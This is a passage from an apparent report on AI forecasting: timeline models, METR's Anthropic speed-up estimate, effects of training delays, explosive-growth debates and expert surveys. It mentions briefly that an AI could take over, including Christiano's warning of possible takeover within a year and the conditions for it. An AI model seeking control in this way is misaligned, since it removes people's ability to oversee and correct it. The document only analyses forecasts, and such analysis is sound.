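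An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the amount above 1. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, expected an Automated Coder at 20, and thought the excess was doubling every five months:

log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a forecast of spring 2028. The five-month doubling time was a compromise. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

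Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Lifland thought his 2030 median for a Superhuman Coder was holding up better than the old model's date of December 2028, and he kept pushing his forecasts later to allow for unknown errors.

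The group also compares the pace of real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which would put the arrival of an Automated Coder in mid-2027. These figures are averages, and individual measures vary widely. The group estimated early in 2026 that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date, while AI companies' revenue was close to the prediction and later passed it.

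### The November 2026 update

Nine months after that grading, the estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues responded within days of METR's report, and warned that their haste might have left some errors in the modelling. They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
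|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
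| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Where a row has two dates, they come from different assumptions. The research-taste date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The capabilities index gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, or July if AI was automating almost nothing a year earlier, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

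The three extrapolations from Anthropic's own data and the research-taste line leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. If that acceleration happens, their dates are too late. But staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them, which would make some of the dates too early. The six estimates also aren't independent, because nearly all of them depend on what happened at one company over about a year, and much of that evidence is what its employees said about themselves.

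Lifland and colleagues got the February date by filtering simulations from the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations with different assumptions about how hard coding is to automate, how quickly research taste improves and so on. They kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up of progress in November 2026 matched 1.7, then looked at when those runs produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement that the best models showed in Epoch AI's trial that autumn.

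When the forecasters also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months more than triples the excess over normal progress, from 0.2 to 0.7, but the speed-up in the typical run had been rising even faster. None of the forecasters adopted February as their median. They concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

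### An outcome the model gave less than 4%

In August, the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The other forecasters' versions had given an even lower chance. One surprise of this size doesn't refute a model, since a forecaster who makes many predictions will sometimes see a 4% event, but this forecast looked only three months ahead and concerned the quantity that everything else in the model depends on.

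Either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a report like METR's would point to a speed-up this large 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to 20%. A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high. The group instead largely accepted the estimate, which implies that the model had been badly overconfident.

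That may well be right. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence, whereas the model's inputs were mostly educated guesses. But it makes the February median hard to trust. Filtering corrects a model whose structure is sound and whose inputs are uncertain. If the structure is wrong, the few surviving runs may have reached 1.7 for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic, and their later course is weak evidence of what will happen next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the inputs and the structure but reached no firm conclusion.

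The simple extrapolations are better support for a date in 2027 because they don't depend on the full model being right. They still assume that the acceleration is real and mostly due to AI.

### Those who expect it later

Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He is cautious because small differences in how quickly progress accelerates make a large difference to the arrival date. Others went further than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 test defines a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

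Tadepalli doubts the figure of 1.7 itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

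Tadepalli also calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculated that this answer implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. These figures understate AI's total effect, however, because OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI.

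Multiplying a speed-up of 1.24 from experiments by 1.12 from AI gives about 1.4. This equals METR's estimate of the total acceleration when it included models from all developers, but is well below its main estimate of 1.9, which Tadepalli's explanation could account for only if AI contributed more. Google DeepMind's recent models also support the explanation, because they caught up with the leaders in public tests even though DeepMind's reported results on automating research look much more modest than Anthropic's.

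Among the original forecasters, FutureSearch has consistently predicted the latest dates. Its *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, moved its median for a Superhuman Coder from 2032 to 2031. Several events in the scenario had begun to resemble real ones, including a model that became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and a company that kept its best model from the public. But FutureSearch still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow progress. Friction with governments may explain part of its disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which now assumes that governments do not intervene. The update also came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its 2031 date doesn't account for the strongest evidence for 2027.

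### What a delay would change

The group also uses its model to estimate how much time a slowdown would gain. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

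The effect is so small because research continues in the meantime. When the training run starts, it can use six more weeks of improved methods, so the company loses little except some weeks of the new model's help.

Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the company has to wait again every time:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
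|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposed as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume that the waits apply throughout the transition. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly estimate, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland confirms the arithmetic but not the assumptions. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the estimated number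 of days.

Limiting the research itself would have a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company without a limit. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

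## Adoption, revenue and economic growth

The AI Futures Project's milestones describe what AI can do inside an AI company. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so its date also depends on how quickly everyone else adopts AI. Some researchers expect adoption to take decades however capable the models become. Others think world output could grow ten times as fast as it does now once AI can do most human work.

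### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. "Normal" doesn't mean minor here, since electricity and the internet also count as normal. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades. A better model changes little until someone builds a product from it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, separates four stages:

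| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation (products) | A code editor with AI | Reliability lags behind ability | Trials of how much users gain |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
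| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars took about 20 years to develop because engineers had to test each version on real roads. If most valuable work resembles driving, developers have to learn from the use of each generation of AI before they can build the next. The essay also describes a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

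Narayanan and Kapoor also think people exaggerate how fast AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that access is not the same as use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. These figures predate the coding agents of late 2025, so they are weak evidence of use today.

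Besides slow change, the essay predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. It also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the error in such tasks is unavoidable and that good human teams with simple tools are already close to the limit. The forecasting prediction is unusually easy to test because AI and human teams can answer the same questions.

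Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it and rejected fast takeoffs, though they conceded in a newsletter footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. That is a large exception, because the AI Futures Project expects something very similar in 2027.

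Narayanan argues that success in the laboratory would not quickly put everyone out of work. He calls it "a little bit silly" to treat AGI and superintelligence as near-automatic results of self-improvement. Clinical trials, for example, often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and no amount of computing removes the need for them. He also thinks that today's models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades of adaptation, so no future release will suddenly produce those gains.

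His best evidence is that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which a company could then safely hand over, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steeply on the benchmarks his team used, while their measures of reliability rose only five or ten percentage points.

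Second Thoughts raises a weakness in the historical comparison. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that installed them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could learn a company's procedures, connect itself to the company's software and train the staff. New firms built around AI could also take customers from firms that adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that societies can choose to use liability law and regulation to keep people in charge. That may be wise, but it makes their forecast partly a recommendation. A forecast of what happens if nobody slows AI down can't assume that governments will follow that recommendation.

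### The case for explosive growth

Economists commonly describe output with the same kind of Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used for AI research:

Y = A × K<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1−α</sup>

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. Economists often set the exponent α at about one-third. At that value, doubling capital while labour stays the same raises output by only 26%, because there are too few people to run the extra machines. Doubling both doubles output. Investors can buy more machines but can't increase the number of workers in the same way, so long-run growth in output per person has depended mostly on better technology.

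If AI can do any job a person can, investment buys labour as well as machines, so the supply of workers can keep up with the supply of capital. Suppose an AI worker, with its chips, power and equipment, costs $100,000 and adds $100,000 a year to output. If its owners reinvest half of that and a fifth of the equipment wears out each year, the AI economy grows 30% a year and doubles in under three years. Some of the AI workers would also do research, which would raise A and speed up growth further.

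In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument and asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, a jump comparable to that of the industrial revolution. They found three reasons to think so: output could again grow faster than its inputs, because AI labour would accumulate along with capital; the AI workforce could expand very quickly; and automating many tasks quickly would itself produce a large increase in output. They judged most of the nine objections they considered unlikely to be decisive, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

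The second of these reasons is the easiest to quantify. Todd estimates that the world's computing power in early 2026 could do the work of about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5. If that capacity keeps tripling every year, it would equal 2.7 billion such workers after three years, not far below the number of people who work today. GPT-5 can't do most whole jobs, so these figures measure quantity rather than skill, and more capable models may need more computation per worker. Todd also expects scarcity to keep such workers expensive at first. One H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run around ten of them, but if they could replace office staff, companies would bid the price up towards a typical white-collar wage of perhaps $50 an hour.

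Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a feedback loop between AI investment and economic growth. Investment pays for chips and better methods, which increase effective compute. This lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. The main result is that growth rises far above its historical rate well before AI can do every task, which would justify spending much more on AI now than companies do. But in the model's basic form, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and businesses adopt AI without the years of reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. GATE is therefore better evidence about how AI could affect growth than about how soon that will happen.

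AI companies' own scenarios are mostly milder. Anthropic has published three, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). At those rates an economy doubles in about 29, 13 and five years. Even the scenario that Anthropic calls extreme, with 12% unemployment, is slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The article also objects that nearly all such studies estimate how much AI could produce, while few examine what people would want it for. In an AI economy, demand for software and advice might be met long before demand for housing or care.

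### Weak links

The main economic objection to explosive growth is that production is only as fast as its slowest necessary part. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 "O-ring" model is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's thousands of working parts could not make up for the failed seal, and tasks related in this way are called complements.

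Suppose making a product takes ten tasks of four hours each, or 40 hours of work, and AI does nine of the tasks instantly at no cost. Each product still needs four hours of human work, so the same staff can make ten times as many.

| Share of tasks AI does | Human hours left per product | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 times |
| 90% | 4 | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100 times |
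| 100% | 0 | No limit from labour |

The tenfold gain assumes that everyone can move to the last task. If ten specialists each did one task, and the nine whose tasks were automated can't learn the last one, output doesn't rise. If AI makes the nine tasks ten times as fast instead of instant, each product takes 7.6 hours and the gain is only about fivefold.

Prices produce the same effect across an economy. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still slow to produce, and overall growth comes to depend on those things. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how Philippe Aghion and colleagues applied it to AI in 2017. In their analysis, automating research could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but in practice the sectors that are hardest to improve hold it back. In a 2026 model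 by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth is slower than one might expect because tasks don't easily replace one another.

Weak links limit output, but a limit of ten times present output is very high. Reaching it in ten years would take growth of about 26% a year, which is explosive by almost any standard, while reaching it in 50 years would take under 5%. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. If the share of tasks that only people can do halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the largest possible gain doubles every year. Similarly, in a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. How much weak links slow growth therefore depends on how long the last few tasks take to automate, which is an assumption in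 these models rather than a prediction.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. By Amdahl's law, output would rise by 30% if writing code had taken just over a quarter of the work and became eight times as fast. Narayanan guesses that the share is about a third, in which case even instant coding would raise output by only half. Counting releases may understate the gain, since each release could now contain more.

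Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, then test it and take responsibility for it, and AI has compressed only the middle step, writing the code. They argue that better models won't compress the other steps, because once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to do the same, and human effort moves to harder decisions. This argument depends on people staying better than AI at some valuable decisions, or insisting on making them. Forecasters of superintelligence expect the first condition to fail.

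### What AI companies' revenue shows

Todd likes revenue as a measure of progress because it is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold over three years, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

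Anthropic's revenue growth sped up in the first half of 2026. By May its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Wiblin, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it about 85-fold in a year. At that pace, it would have equalled world economic output in early 2028. Its gross margin on running models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so it was not winning customers by selling at a loss.

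Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Revenue for the quarter was still $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Annualized, growth fell from 35-fold to just under fivefold, which was roughly the industry's pace in 2025. At the new rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal world output in about 2031 instead of 2028, which mostly shows how unreliable such extrapolations are.

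A shortage of chips may have caused the slowdown. Todd had predicted in the spring that such a shortage would slow growth, and Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a chip shortage, weaker demand or stronger competition.

Revenue is good evidence that businesses find AI useful, but it is a poor measure of how much work AI does. When an AI does a $30 coding job for $0.30, only the 30 cents counts as revenue. A rise in prices also increases revenue without the AI doing any extra work. The $200 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to reach by the end of 2026 is only about 0.2% of world output, so AI companies' sales could grow severalfold before their effect on world growth became easy to see.

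### Jobs and productivity

AI's clearest effects on employment are on hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study excludes the self-employed, so part of the slowdown may come from engineers starting businesses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI,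 which suggests that something else explains part of the decline.

Layoff announcements are much weaker evidence. New York State asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies have a reason not to tell the state that AI was a cause, but they also have an incentive to blame AI in public. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI because it sounds better than money trouble. In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were already using.

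Stable employment doesn't show that AI is weak, because demand for workers depends on prices, law and customers' tastes as well as on what AI can do. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has barely changed, partly because cheaper translation led people to translate more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and the number of radiologists has since grown.

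Productivity would be the most direct sign of a transition, but the effects so far are small and hard to measure. The 2024 estimate of working hours implied a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points in labour productivity, equivalent to a 25% gain during the hours when people used AI. If AI use spread to half of all working hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by about an eighth. Spread over ten years, that would add a little more than one percentage point a year to growth, about what broadband added in America in the late 1990s, according to the Bennett School article. AI that only assists people may therefore produce a boom similar in size to past ones. Explosive growth requires AI that replaces people in most tasks, which has not yet happened in any economy.

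Everyday life has changed even less. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "still a rounding error" in daily life and describes a few weeks away from work when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all.

### Fast in the laboratory, slow outside

The transition could still be very fast inside AI companies, because nearly every limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe is weaker there. The developers of a new model are also its first users. They know its faults, can connect it to their own systems the day they finish training it, and don't need a regulator's approval to let it run experiments. If it writes a bad training program, the company loses some computing time, whereas a bad medical decision can kill a patient. Much of the work is done on computers, where results come back in hours or weeks.

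Cunningham and colleagues think AI might get better mainly at improving AI, in which case progress could be fast in the laboratory and slow outside it. They also distinguish between work that AI could do and work that companies have actually automated. AI might be able to do all of a company's research as well as people and at the same cost, while the company keeps employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

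Suppose AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2028 and becomes superintelligent a year later. It designs a promising drug within days, but patients can't get it until 2039, after a ten-year trial. Power stations, houses and new laws would also take as long as usual at first. The abrupt change in AI ability might therefore hardly show in world output for several years.

The speed of AI progress in the laboratory and the speed of adoption affect each other. Slow adoption can hold back the laboratories, because they depend on customers and investors for the money to buy chips. A fast transition in the laboratory could also speed up adoption, since superintelligent AI might design better robots, run shorter trials or persuade governments to change the rules. Past technologies are a poor guide to how much of the delay AI could remove, because people had to do the work of adapting to them.

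Economic statistics would give only a late warning of a fast transition. Growth of 20% a year would be strong evidence that one was under way, but ordinary growth does little to show that none has begun. If the step from AI that matches the best human researchers to superintelligence takes about a year, it could be over before anything unusual appeared in the national accounts.

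## Surveys, forecasting panels and their track record

Another way to estimate a date is to ask people who follow AI and combine their answers. People can weigh evidence that no model includes, but they may share blind spots. Their answers range from next year to the next century, and much of that spread comes from how the question is worded.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences, using almost the same questions each time. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

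The median forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years in the 2023 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the median as 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in a separate 2019 survey. It was still 2060 in the 2022 survey of 738 researchers. The obvious explanation for the drop is the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but AI Impacts also widened its sample from two conferences to six publication venues, and results can depend heavily on who is asked. Among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, even though the median among new respondents in 2019 was close to the 2016 figure.

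The survey's two main medians are 69 years apart because they come from two wordings of nearly the same question. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their median was 2047. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but the question was about what could be automated. A likelier reason is that thinking about occupations brings to mind particular jobs that seem hard to automate.

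Sarma and colleagues report that even with a fixed definition, the way a survey frames its question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The analysis adds more uncertainty. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and turning these into one curve takes several judgements about how to fit each person's answers and combine them, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). For example, suppose four out of ten researchers are sure the milestone will come before 2040, and six are sure it will come after 2100. Averaging their probabilities gives a 40% chance by 2040, but the median researcher's date is after 2100. The figure of 2047 is a rough summary of very different opinions, so a difference of five years means little.

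### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since summer 2025. It compares experts' forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so most of them don't build AI.

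The panel gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
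- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters both put an 80% chance on more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s.

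Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can also be mistaken for probabilities. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

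The panel now expects slightly larger effects from AI than it did at first. In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated AI on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. The experts now give a 35% chance that AI will be comparable to electricity (level 8) by 2040, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture (level 9) and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans (level 10). Among people who answered both times, the average rose over nine months by 0.2 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Coding agents that could carry out large projects arrived during those months.

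The tenth wave, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, covered the consequences of rapid progress instead of its date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Even 10% is far below the roughly 19% a year in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks by 2030, so most of the experts must expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to last for decades.

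### Public platforms and AI forecasters

Anyone can submit or revise a forecast at any time on public platforms such as Metaculus, so the combined estimate responds to news faster than a survey can. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on Metaculus's AGI questions fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. The estimates fell even for a definition of AGI that includes robotics, which the LEAP definition leaves out.

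These platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. The forecasts covered periods from hours to years. An AGI question that may stay open until the 2040s is a different kind of problem, because forecasters get no feedback in time to learn from it.

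AI can now make such forecasts itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that ordinary models such as Claude are about six months behind. These results are an early test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't forecast meaningfully better than trained people, which a clear AI lead would refute but a tie would not. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if some event happened.

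METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* examined the effect of automating AI research, because some economic models imply that automation could compress many years of progress into months. According to its introduction, AI agents might match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. That estimate already looks cautious, since on METR's own trend AI agents would complete month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028. Research projects, however, are harder to define and check than software tasks.

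### Individual forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Christiano gave the most alarming forecast, a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz presents this as a risk within that period, not as Christiano's median date. A takeover would also depend on more than the systems' abilities. They would have to want control, or at least act as if they did, and people would have to fail to stop them. So someone could expect superintelligence in 2027 and still think a takeover that year unlikely.

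*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global catastrophic risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"; Lee, 2026) notes that of the ten predictions in the previous year's report, two came true, five partly did and three failed. Benaich grades predictions with several conditions on every condition, which is stricter than usual, but the AGI prediction cannot be graded under any rule without a definition.

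Toby Ord, who analysed the length of improvement cycles, argues for broad timelines, with probability spread over a wide range of dates. The disagreements about bottlenecks and the returns to research are good reasons to do this. Someone with a broad distribution can take 2027 seriously while also giving a substantial chance to the 2040s. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, reaches a similar practical conclusion. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence arrives later.

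The forecasts below have different milestones, so the gaps between the dates are not all disagreements.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but likely by the end of 2028 |
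| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Over decades |

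Erdil and Patel disagree, because AI as good as the best experts in every field should be able to automate at least all desk work. The median LEAP expert is the most sceptical about what AI will be able to do, giving about a 40% chance that AGI comes after 2065 or never. But the panel answered six months before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

### How recent forecasts turned out

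*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that something a leader expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

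Four of the questions show how large the errors were:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
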